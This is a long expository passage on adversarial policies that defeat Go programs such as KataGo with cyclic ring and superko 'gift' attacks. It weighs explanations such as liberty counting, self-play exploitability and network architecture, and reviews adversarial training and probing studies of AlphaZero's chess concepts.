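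The idea must account for the third pair of boards in the activation experiment, where the ring was closed on one board and had a gap on the other that KataGo could still fill. M4 and K15 differed between the two boards, so the network doesn't treat every gap as closed. It may distinguish between gaps that are easy to cut and gaps that aren't, or it may respond in proportion to how likely the ring is to close. Testing this would require positions in which the same gap becomes gradually harder to cut.

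This extension also makes the theory harder to refute. If liberty totals can cross some gaps but not others, almost any misjudged ring can be called a loop after the fact. Testing the theory requires an independent way to tell which stones the network treats as connected. KataGo's ownership map might provide one, since stones that the network predicts will live or die together should have similar values.

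Loops also can't account for all of KataGo's misjudgments, since most of the large groups that the adversary captured partway through its training did not form loops. KataGo evidently has some trouble with large groups in general, at least when it doesn't search. Loops may make an already imprecise estimate much worse, which would explain why the attacks that beat KataGo even when it searches a lot depend on loops.

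### Looking for the count itself

The most direct test would be to find the running totals inside the network. Haoxing Du, a researcher who had worked at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, commented on the explainer that this was an obvious problem for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. She thought it was probably not very hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. Her analysis of Leela Zero hadn't looked at the attack, and a group in a Redwood research programme that studied a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far". No work published since then appears to trace how KataGo judges a ring, from its input to its final estimate.

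A researcher could look for the totals by training a probe, a simple formula that estimates the number of liberties from the network's activations. The probe would be trained on ordinary groups with four or more liberties, for which the input gives no count, and then applied to rings. If Wu is right, its estimates for a ring should be roughly correct in the early layers and then become increasingly large multiples of the correct number. If the network instead relies on a rule that groups enclosing an enemy are safe, the estimates should be about right in every layer, even though KataGo misjudges the ring.

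The toy formula can be tested without looking inside the network. It predicts that the error grows with the ring's liberties and shrinks with its length, as long as the ring is too large to recognise as a shape. The pairs that Wang and colleagues made keep both nearly constant and change only whether the ring closes. Comparing rings with the same status but different lengths and liberties would show whether KataGo's overconfidence follows the formula.

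A third experiment would show whether M4 and K15 contribute to the mistake. A researcher could run the network on a closed ring, replace the values in those two channels with the values from the matching board where the ring is broken, and then run the remaining layers. If the evaluation became correct, the channels would help produce the wrong answer. That result wouldn't show what they represent, since replacing a channel that only carried the network's estimate of who is winning would have the same effect. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment at earlier layers, on the ring's own points, to find where the closed and broken rings first lead to different estimates.

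## The view that self-play training leaves any program exploitable

The particular mistake that Wu's theory tries to explain may need less explanation than the theory assumes. KataGo learned by playing itself, and self-play doesn't guarantee safety against every opponent, so a long enough search for a weakness was likely to find one. On this view, the ring is just the weakness that the search found, and the attack is evidence about how such programs train but provides little evidence about which concepts they have.

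### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The value of the game is the average payoff that a player receives when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible reply to it beats that value:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here $\pi$ is the strategy under attack, $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average payoff to an opponent who plays $\sigma$ against it, and $v$ is the value of the game to that opponent.

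In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always makes the same choice gets these results:

| Reply | Wins | Losses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

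An opponent can't do better by mixing the three replies than by always playing the best one, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

The best reply to a flawed strategy can be a very bad strategy against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper loses every game to scissors, so her exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player she beats. Similarly, the cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to novices.

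Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, because the game has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. A trained adversary's average payoff gives a lower limit, since the best possible opponent would do at least as well. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is an average payoff of 0.946 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play by both sides would give an average payoff of zero.

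Exploitability is a crude measure for Go, however. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so if a program always answers a position in the same way, an opponent who knows one winning sequence for each colour can repeat it in every game, however obscure it is. Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots, because Go is too complex to play perfectly. How hard a weakness is to find is a more useful measure.

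*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) shows that a program's exact exploitability doesn't determine how hard it is for an opponent to learn to exploit it. The paper compares two programs for a small version of poker whose exact exploitabilities were almost the same, 1.01 and 1. One always folded, and the other played a rough approximation of perfect poker. A learning opponent found the program that always folded much easier to exploit.

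### Why self-play can miss its own weaknesses

An idealised form of self-play leads to unexploitable play. In the classic version, fictitious play, each side repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of its opponent's past play. A rock-paper-scissors player who starts with rock will switch to paper, later to scissors, and then back to rock. The switching never ends, but the share of each choice over the whole history approaches one third.

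The proof requires an exact best reply at every step, and its result applies to the average of the strategies from all the steps. KataGo's training neither computes exact best replies nor averages past strategies. Each round makes the network slightly better at the positions that arise when it plays itself. An exact best reply to KataGo would have exploited its misjudgment of rings as soon as it appeared, but a slightly improved KataGo plays much as it did before.

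If each new version only has to beat the latest one, training can go round in circles. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, rock beats scissors, and after three apparent improvements the player is back where it started. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where every player $x$ has a rating $f(x)$ and the expected result between two players depends only on the difference:

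$$\phi(x, y) = f(x) - f(y)$$

In a purely cyclic game, by contrast, each player's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents, so no player is better than another overall. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. They also tested training methods on games with a large cyclic part, in which players divide limited resources between several contests. In these games, training against a weighted mixture of earlier players greatly outperformed self-play. The researchers name chess and Go among the games where self-play has worked well.

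*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game non-transitive if it has at least one set of three strategies in which A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. Go is non-transitive by this definition, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats a human amateur, but the adversary doesn't beat the amateur. The definition doesn't require such sets to be common, and there was a reason to expect few involving a program as strong as KataGo.

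Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are most common among players of moderate skill and rare among the best. Moderate players have different styles, and some styles counter others, while results between the best players depend mostly on skill. If we plot skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, the shape looks like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this pattern in games people played on Lichess in 2020, with cycles most common at the middle ratings, where most players are.

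Wang and colleagues regard their result as a counterexample, since KataGo is near the top and still belongs to a cycle. The spinning-top claim can survive this if it compares only players of similar skill, because the adversary is far weaker than KataGo in ordinary play. But then the claim gives little assurance that a strong program is safe, since a much weaker player may still beat it. The chess records couldn't have revealed this problem, because they come from people who played many different opponents, and none of them spent a million games learning to beat one player. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that a player who seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

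Self-play also tends to hide a mistake that both sides share. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring as safe. The program doesn't defend the ring when it owns it, and doesn't attack it when playing the other side, because the same value head rates the attack as hopeless. Training therefore gets few games that could correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, because their transformer program also had it despite using a different kind of network.

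### Failures without rings

If self-play generally leaves programs exploitable, they should have weaknesses in other games and in Go positions without rings. *Adversarial Policies*, a 2020 paper by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, introduced the idea of training an opponent against a frozen victim. Its victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned a competitive game by self-play. Tseng and colleagues note that these victims performed below human level, so they might have been vulnerable only because they played badly. According to Wang and colleagues, an adversary in such environments can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. KataGo was a harder test of the same idea because neither limitation applies to it.

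Timbers and colleagues attacked programs much closer to KataGo. They trained two versions of AlphaZero for Go. The value head learned from final results in the first version and from the program's own estimates 25 steps later in the second. The second version was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them, but it was also easier to exploit. When the victim used 800 simulations per move, a trained opponent won about 40% of its games against the second version and about 20% against the first.

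The researchers then trained the opponent in stages, starting against AlphaZero with a single simulation and increasing the number to 800, which improved its results considerably. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing that the opponent won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman. These results support the view that self-play leaves strong Go programs exploitable, but win rates alone don't show what mistakes the programs made, and some of those mistakes may have involved rings.

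In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from recorded games instead of training an opponent. They placed the stones mostly inside territory that one side already controlled. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it scored no higher than passing in a stronger search with 800 simulations. In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones, and KataGo finds the move. After the researchers add two stones on the edge of the board, KataGo saves four of its own stones instead and gives up much more territory than it keeps.

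Adding two stones could make KataGo play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games tested, when KataGo used 50 simulations. Against networks without search, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Amateur players checked some of the examples and judged the program's move obviously inferior in 90% of them.

Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could add both stones in a game, because one of them belongs to the victim. An attacker who could choose the victim's moves could simply make it resign. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and this history implies that KataGo has just wasted a turn, so part of the error may come from the false history and not from the stones. Fifty simulations is also less search than the 2022 network needs to be clearly superhuman. The experiment is still good evidence that the network's judgment can be fragile in fairly ordinary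 positions, but not that an opponent can exploit this to win.

Another example is a position that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black can capture a large white group by connecting several separate columns of stones around it. If White plays in a gap between two columns, Black must connect those two immediately. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any two columns that are still apart. A person can always win by following this rule, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

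The researchers suggest that KataGo struggles because Black has to play a long sequence without a single mistake. They don't attribute the failure to a ring. If the position required 20 correct replies, for example, and KataGo had a 2.5% chance of missing each one, it would fail about 40% of the time. The failure looks more like unreliable execution than a false belief about which groups are safe. The position is also quite unlike anything in a real game, so it doesn't give an opponent a way to win from an empty board.

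### A frozen program and a person who adapts

People seem to have no weakness as absurd as KataGo's, but nobody has searched for one in the same way. The adversary trained on about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo. It used 600 visits for each of its moves, so it must have queried KataGo's network billions of times. A person who played ten games a day would need about 270 years to play a million, and she would change her play long before the end, because most people who had lost one large ring of stones would watch for the next.

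A fair comparison would need a human player whom researchers could reset to exactly the same state after each game and question about any position. An adversarial search against such a player might find a sequence of odd moves that made a professional blunder every time. Researchers could run the search on a network that imitates a particular player, but they couldn't be sure that a weakness they found belonged to the player and not to the imitation.

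No such weakness has been found in human players so far, but this is weak evidence that none exists. People didn't find the cyclic attack through ordinary play either, even though they could play the same version of KataGo repeatedly and adjust their strategy. Human players do have the advantage of learning from many opponents who are trying to exploit them. This is closer to training against a varied population, which researchers have proposed as a defence for programs.

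The comparison undermines any general claim that programs are more exploitable than people, but it doesn't explain why people judge rings correctly. A competent amateur can see that a surrounded ring is running out of liberties, and find the defence during the game, without having lost one before. Pelrine's wins also show that using the weakness doesn't require such a search, even if discovering it did.

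### Why this weakness

Exploitability theory predicts that a flawed strategy has a winning reply, but not what that reply is. In the rock-paper-scissors example, paper is the best reply because the player chooses rock too often, so understanding why paper wins requires understanding why the player favours rock.

Some known weaknesses of Go programs are much narrower than the weakness with rings that the cyclic attack exploits. Wang and colleagues mention mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally beats a program, but usually a good move becomes available that also breaks the symmetry. They single out the weakness with rings because it affects the best programs even with a great deal of search, consistently decides games, and doesn't depend on exact positions. People have also won with the cyclic attack, and it has beaten other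 teams' programs. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the programs share a structured error.

Such programs also share a training method, so self-play could be the common cause. It can explain why contested rings are so rare in their training games, but that rarity doesn't determine what a network will predict when one appears. The network could underestimate the safety of all rings, or overestimate it for some and underestimate it for others. An adversary trained against KataGo was likely to find overconfidence, because it looks for mistakes that lose games, and needless caution seldom does. But Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also left endangered rings undefended, even though no adversary had trained against them. Wu's counting theory predicts errors in this direction, since counting the same liberties twice always makes a group look safer. His theory is compatible with the self-play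 view, because self-play could keep rings rare while the network's way of judging groups determines how it misjudges them.

The error may not require self-play. Tseng and colleagues cite another team's network, part convolutional and part transformer, which learned from recorded games instead of playing itself. It judged ring positions more reliably than a comparable convolutional network but still misjudged some of them. Records of strong play contain very few contested rings, whoever the players are, so a network trained on them can also lack the examples it needs.

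## Whether more examples or a different network removes the flaw

Neither training on more rings nor changing the network has removed the flaw. More examples should help if KataGo misjudges rings because they hardly ever occur in self-play. Programs trained on rings do learn to beat the attacks they have seen, but new adversaries keep finding other rings that work. A different kind of network should do better if the cause is that convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points, but a program built on a transformer loses to the same kind of attack.

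### Adding rings to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions modelled on the original adversary's strategy to KataGo's training. At first only 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from one of them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other rings that the program misjudged. KataGo played both sides of these games to the end, so the results provided training data for the value head on which rings survive.

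The original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply, according to Tseng and colleagues, but in the end it stopped winning. Wang and colleagues had meanwhile trained it further against KataGo's May 2023 network, and the new version won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much ring training:

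| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift (no ring) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

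These networks play at a superhuman level from about 64 visits, so 65,536 visits is roughly a thousand times what they need. The compute figures for each adversary include the training of any earlier adversary it was built on. The extra training alone takes much less compute. Turning the May 2023 adversary into one that beats the May 2024 network took 293 days on a V100 GPU, about 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

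In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. This correction took effect faster than the original one. But the researchers then trained another adversary, which found a larger, oblong ring that the May network also misjudged.

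KataGo had evidently been misjudging larger rings before the positions were added, and training on other rings did not correct this. The larger ring also worked against older networks. With KataGo at 65,536 visits, it beat the December network in 35% of games, while the adversary trained specifically against that network won 27% after nearly four times as much extra training.

Ring training also seems to have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The adversary that beat the December network built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had few other options. Extra search is still a poor remedy. KataGo needs more additional search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself, even though those adversaries play poor Go apart from the trap.

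*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine copied both ring attacks by hand against the December network. With the narrower attack, he failed more than 20 times before he won a game, with KataGo at 512 visits. He could surround the ring, but KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off the ring's tail as a distraction, with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo correctly let him capture the tail, because connecting it would have lost the whole ring. It then had one turn left to save the ring by capturing part of the inner group, but it played elsewhere.

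The larger ring was easier to win with. Pelrine won on his third attempt, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. So how hard it is to beat a ring-trained network depends heavily on which ring the attacker chooses.

### The gift attack

To find a different kind of weakness, Tseng and colleagues took a checkpoint of the original adversary from before it had adopted the ring strategy and trained it against the December 2023 network. The adversary learned to win without building a ring.

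The attack relies on a small pattern in which KataGo has one stone in the middle of a row of three points, with the points on either side empty. When KataGo fills one of them, its two connected stones have only the third point as a liberty, and the adversary plays there and captures both. The adversary's capturing stone has only one liberty, the middle point, so KataGo would normally play there and capture it. But this would restore the board to its position before KataGo added its second stone, which the superko rule forbids. An ordinary ko rule, which bars only the immediate recapture of a single stone by a single stone, would allow the capture.

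If the adversary has a dead group next to this pattern, capturing the stones can give the group the space it needs for a second eye. KataGo could still prevent this by making a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer, which would change the board and make the recapture legal. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo's estimated chance of winning reaches 98% by move 24. The adversary later places stones in KataGo's territory that would die with correct play. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. After move 263, the adversary has an eye at the top of the board, so offering two stones there again would save the adversary's group, and KataGo does so at move 344. KataGo still seems to be ahead after that, but it does the same thing on the left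 side at move 366, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions in such positions did not change when he changed the superko rule in the input. The same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and never learned the exception. His explanation for rings also involves a simple rule that fits nearly all the training games, but this flaw has nothing to do with counting around a loop.

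The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search can find it much sooner than it finds a doomed ring. Pelrine won a game with the gift attack when KataGo had one visit. At 256 and 512 visits he failed several times because KataGo did not offer the gift, even though he could set up the necessary shapes. The trained adversary's 91% win rate at 512 visits seems to depend on balancing the value of moves elsewhere on the board, so that KataGo neither finds a better move nor examines the gift closely enough.

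Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so this second fault is not limited to one network. Training on examples stopped this adversary completely, but the researchers did not train a new gift adversary against the corrected network, so nobody knows whether a variation would still work.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own training adds a few positions, which its developer has to find or draw, to an enormous number of ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method that needs no Go knowledge. They started from the 2022 network and trained it against the original cyclic adversary until the network's win rate stopped improving. Then they froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this for nine rounds. In the defensive half of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the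 rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, although its opponents were playing a weak and obvious strategy, and it still lost many games at very low visits. The ninth round ran longer than usual, and by its end KataGo was winning 74% of games at 8 visits, up from 49%, while its win rate at 300 visits stayed near 97%. Results with little search best reflect the network's own judgment, so the network probably still misjudged many rings that it had trained on directly, and search compensated for these errors.

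The researchers then trained the adversary once more, for longer than in previous rounds. It won 59% of its games against the final hardened network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had used 26% as much training compute as the network. Its typical inner group is a diamond of four stones. In one game shown in *Iterated adversarial training*, the ring closes around the diamond by move 80, and the adversary captures the ring on move 231.

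This adversary had taken part in all nine rounds, so it might have learned from the intermediate versions of KataGo. The researchers also trained two others that had never played those versions:

| Adversary | Starting point | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Early checkpoint, before rings | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | Original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | 9% |

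The atari adversary described earlier learned to build rings even though it started from a checkpoint that did not use them. It won 13% of its games even without using search. The stalling adversary passes on its first few turns and then builds a fairly conventional ring. When KataGo plays White, it could end the game and win by komi if it passed too, but a default setting prevents this. The researchers aren't sure what the passes achieve. They expect that if the setting had been changed, training would just have produced a different attack.

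Both of these adversaries stopped improving before they could beat the hardened network at high visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to do so against the 2022 network. The nine rounds therefore gave KataGo some protection against rings it had never encountered, as long as it could search, but the ninth-round adversary shows that this protection is incomplete.

KataGo's continued success against earlier adversaries is weaker evidence of a general skill than it might seem, because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. Each new adversary could usually beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, even though its own training data no longer included games against them. If a hardened network misjudges a ring, less hardened ones usually do too, which fits the larger ring's success against older KataGo networks. Ring training seems to remove some of the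 network's many existing errors, and there is little sign that it creates new ones.

Training the attackers for this method took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, which limited how many kinds of ring KataGo could learn from. The method also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The unhardened 2022 network wins 66% of its games against the hardened one at 4,096 visits.

### One large family of rings

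Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's learning doesn't carry over smoothly between kinds of ring. Wu puts less weight on the differences between the attacks. He thinks the atari attack, the attack on the transformer and the others all belong to one very large family, and that which one an adversary finds is partly chance. Once it has a ring that works, there is little pressure on it to find others.

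To the usual variations in capturing races, Wu adds several that concern the ring itself. It may be long or short, and solid or loosely connected. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided, and there may be another ring inside the first. Even a coarse count gets large. With three lengths, three kinds of eye, three states for the inner group, three yes-or-no features and five possible liberty counts for each of three groups, there are

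$$3^3 \times 2^3 \times 5^3 = 27{,}000$$

combinations.

Ordinary capturing races vary as much as rings do, and Wu points out that professionals who have studied them all their lives still get some wrong. Self-play produces enough of these races for the network to learn most of them. Too little of what it learns carries over to rings, and rings are too rare for it to learn them separately.

The two sides agree that learning about some races or rings does not teach a network enough about others, but they differ on how bad a failure this is. In the main ring attacks, KataGo only had to capture the weak inner group in time, so failing on a new ring is harder to excuse than it would be if the rings posed difficult tactical problems. The 27,000 combinations matter much less to a player who recognises that this defence works in most of them.

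Wu's argument is stronger as a warning about how to read the win rates. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, so even if KataGo judged 99 kinds out of 100 correctly, an opponent that could reliably steer the game towards the remaining one would still win almost every time. A 56% win rate is therefore compatible with Wu's statement that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, and it does not mean that KataGo misjudges half of all rings. For the same reason, a program that scores well on a collection of test positions may still lose to a trained opponent.

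Adversaries with different starting points and different victims repeatedly exploit rings, which suggests that the ring errors have a common cause, even though each correction carries over only to similar positions. A cleaner way to test how far corrections carry over would be to train a network on, for example, rings with small eyes and then measure how accurately it evaluates rings with large ones. The attacks only approximate this test, because each adversary searches for whatever the training left out.

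### A network without convolutions

Wu's counting theory assumes that the network's layers mostly connect neighbouring points. But each layer of a transformer recomputes the information at every point as a weighted mixture of the information at all the others, with weights that depend on that information. Information about a liberty on one side of a ring can therefore reach a stone on the opposite side in a single layer.

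Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer first designed for images, and trained it from scratch by self-play. It learns more slowly than a convolutional program and is weaker at the same search budget, but they estimate that it reaches a rating of 3,877 at 32,768 visits, equal to the highest that any person had achieved. *Vision transformer*, the website's account of the program, reports three games that it played against professionals with 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang (7-dan) and split two games with Ryan Li (4-dan).

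The transformer fell behind and lost when Li played the flying dagger opening. KataGo had learned to handle this opening from hand-made positions, which the transformer's training did not include. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, and the transformer won by four points. The flying dagger begins from a particular arrangement in one corner, so a set of examples can cover its main lines. Rings have no fixed starting point, which may be why training on examples has worked less well for them.

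Without further training, the original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. After more training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also used a ring to beat the transformer at that visit count.

The new adversary's games usually end with a crowded board and the transformer holding a huge centre, which consists mostly of the ring and the stones inside it. In one game, the transformer captures the inner group at move 255, which ought to have removed the danger. The adversary then plays back into the empty space and forms another group there, and by move 283 the transformer has lost the ring. A defender may therefore have to capture more than once, although a person who understood why the ring was in danger would presumably see that the threat had returned.

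These losses show that a program can misjudge rings without convolutions, but the transformer may make the error in a different way. It might have learned to pass totals from stone to stone, though its design allows more direct methods, or it might rely on another faulty rule. Nobody has compared its internal activity on closed and broken rings the way Wang and colleagues did for KataGo.

The test also changed only one of the two causes that Wu proposed. The transformer learned entirely from self-play, so rings were presumably as rare for it as for the early KataGo. We would expect it to fail if the lack of examples is the main problem. It had also trained for only 563 GPU-days, less than 2% of the compute used for KataGo's December 2023 network. The adversary's additional training alone used almost three-quarters as much compute as the transformer's training. Tseng and colleagues leave open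 whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly.

### A hybrid network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. The work comes from Ti-Rong Wu's group in Taiwan, not from KataGo's David Wu. The network has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, arranged so that it first extracts local patterns and then repeatedly combines them across the board. The researchers compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks and trained both on the same million games by strong players on Tygem, an online Go server.

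The tests used 24 games in which the original adversary had built rings against KataGo. In one test, the networks predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game. In another, the networks took over from positions where a ring was already on the board and played the adversary 30 times from each position, for 720 games in all.

| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
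| Mean squared error in judging rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which the adversary's attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The ownership predictions run from −1 to 1, so a completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. A network would average about 1.07 if it predicted 0 every time, or if it were completely right about 73% of the stones and completely wrong about the other 27%. The attack success rate of 23.91% fits the second possibility better, but the average alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Either way, the hybrid still has a substantial problem with rings.

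Both networks learned from the same games, so the large improvement must come from the design. Architecture therefore seems to affect how often a network misjudges rings, even though replacing convolutions entirely did not prevent the attack. The hybrid also judged ladders better, another pattern that can stretch across the whole board, so its advantage probably comes from handling distant information in general.

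It is less clear that the advantage would carry over to a network of KataGo's size. In a network with ten blocks of two convolutions each, information can travel only about 20 points, barely enough to cross the board. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that a very shallow convolutional network cannot process the whole board and will be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races. The ten-block network may have had a milder form of this problem. KataGo's 2022 network had four times as many blocks and still failed, so distance alone cannot explain the failure of networks that deep.

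Ju and colleagues also didn't train the adversary against the hybrid, which is the hardest part of the test. The pure transformer had looked even safer against the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of full games, until Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further. That percentage isn't directly comparable with the hybrid's, because the hybrid's games began with a ring already in place. But a low loss rate against an adversary trained against another program is not enough to call a network safe.

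### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since the last published attacks. In his most recent public assessment, an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that added examples have fixed most of the problem but not all of it. The interview may have taken place somewhat earlier, since the interviewer thinks the attack research came out "a year or two ago".

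In April 2025, the KataGo project warned that a strong network some competitive players had tuned privately might fall behind the official networks on certain unspecified blind spots, because the official networks were being trained to correct these throughout 2025. Rings are a likely candidate, but Wu has used the same method for other misjudged positions.

The KataGo project uploaded its first transformers to the main training run on August 25, 2026, and was about to use them for self-play, according to its update log. By mid-September, training was fast and healthy, but the developers believed the transformers were still weaker than they should be because of training problems they were trying to fix. The highest-rated network on the project's site is now a transformer.

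Rings don't appear in the log, and nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks. The new networks can connect distant points directly, and if KataGo has kept its ring positions in the training games, they have also trained on many examples. Earlier tests covered these remedies only separately. The KataGo networks of 2023 and 2024 had trained on rings but were convolutional, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer had no added rings to learn from. Judging by the earlier results, the new networks should handle familiar rings well and still misjudge some unfamiliar ones. Researchers would have to train a new adversary to test this, because the old adversaries' failure would show only that KataGo had learned the old attacks.

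## Whether strong programs also use concepts people lack

Go programs miss some distinctions that people draw easily, but they might also draw useful ones that people don't. Playing strength alone doesn't show whether they do. KataGo nearly beat Shin Jin-seo after giving him a two-stone handicap, but a player with only familiar ideas might do the same by calculating far more. Without search, KataGo's 2022 network is only about as strong as a weak professional.

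A network might contain a human concept and compute it much as a person would. It might draw the same distinction as people but by a method no person would use. Or it might contain an alien concept, for which people have no word or habit. Much of the evidence comes from chess, because conventional chess engines already contain formulas for many human concepts, and researchers can compare a network with those formulas.

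### Human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in its network. They used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a fact about the position from the network's activations.

They treated a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. "The player to move has both bishops" gives 1 or 0. More complicated concepts, such as king safety and the mobility of the pieces, came from the evaluation formulas of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, many of them narrower, such as forks and pins. For each concept, they fitted a formula to every layer at many stages of training:

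$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the layer's 16,384 activations, and fitting sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to bring $g$ as close as possible to the concept's value on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe is deliberately weak because a more powerful one might itself compute the concept from the locations of the pieces, and we would then learn little about AlphaZero from its success.

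For concepts with a range of values, the score on unseen positions is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-g)^2}{\sum (c-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the concept's true value in each position and $\bar c$ is its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As controls, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board input and on random numbers. A probe that does better on a later layer than on the input shows that the network has made the concept easier to read off. The network can't have added any information, since the position already determines all these concepts.

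The probes recovered many human concepts. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, $r^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, up from a very low value early in training. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead before any search begins. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this range depends heavily on the position.

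The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation had the largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture in progress because its search automatically looks further when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for the capture. The two programs appear to divide the work between evaluation and search differently, but people can easily understand both approaches.

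Other concepts were hard to find, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This doesn't prove that they are absent, because the penalty on weights may make it harder to detect anything that depends on many pieces at once, and most of the low-scoring concepts involved pawns.

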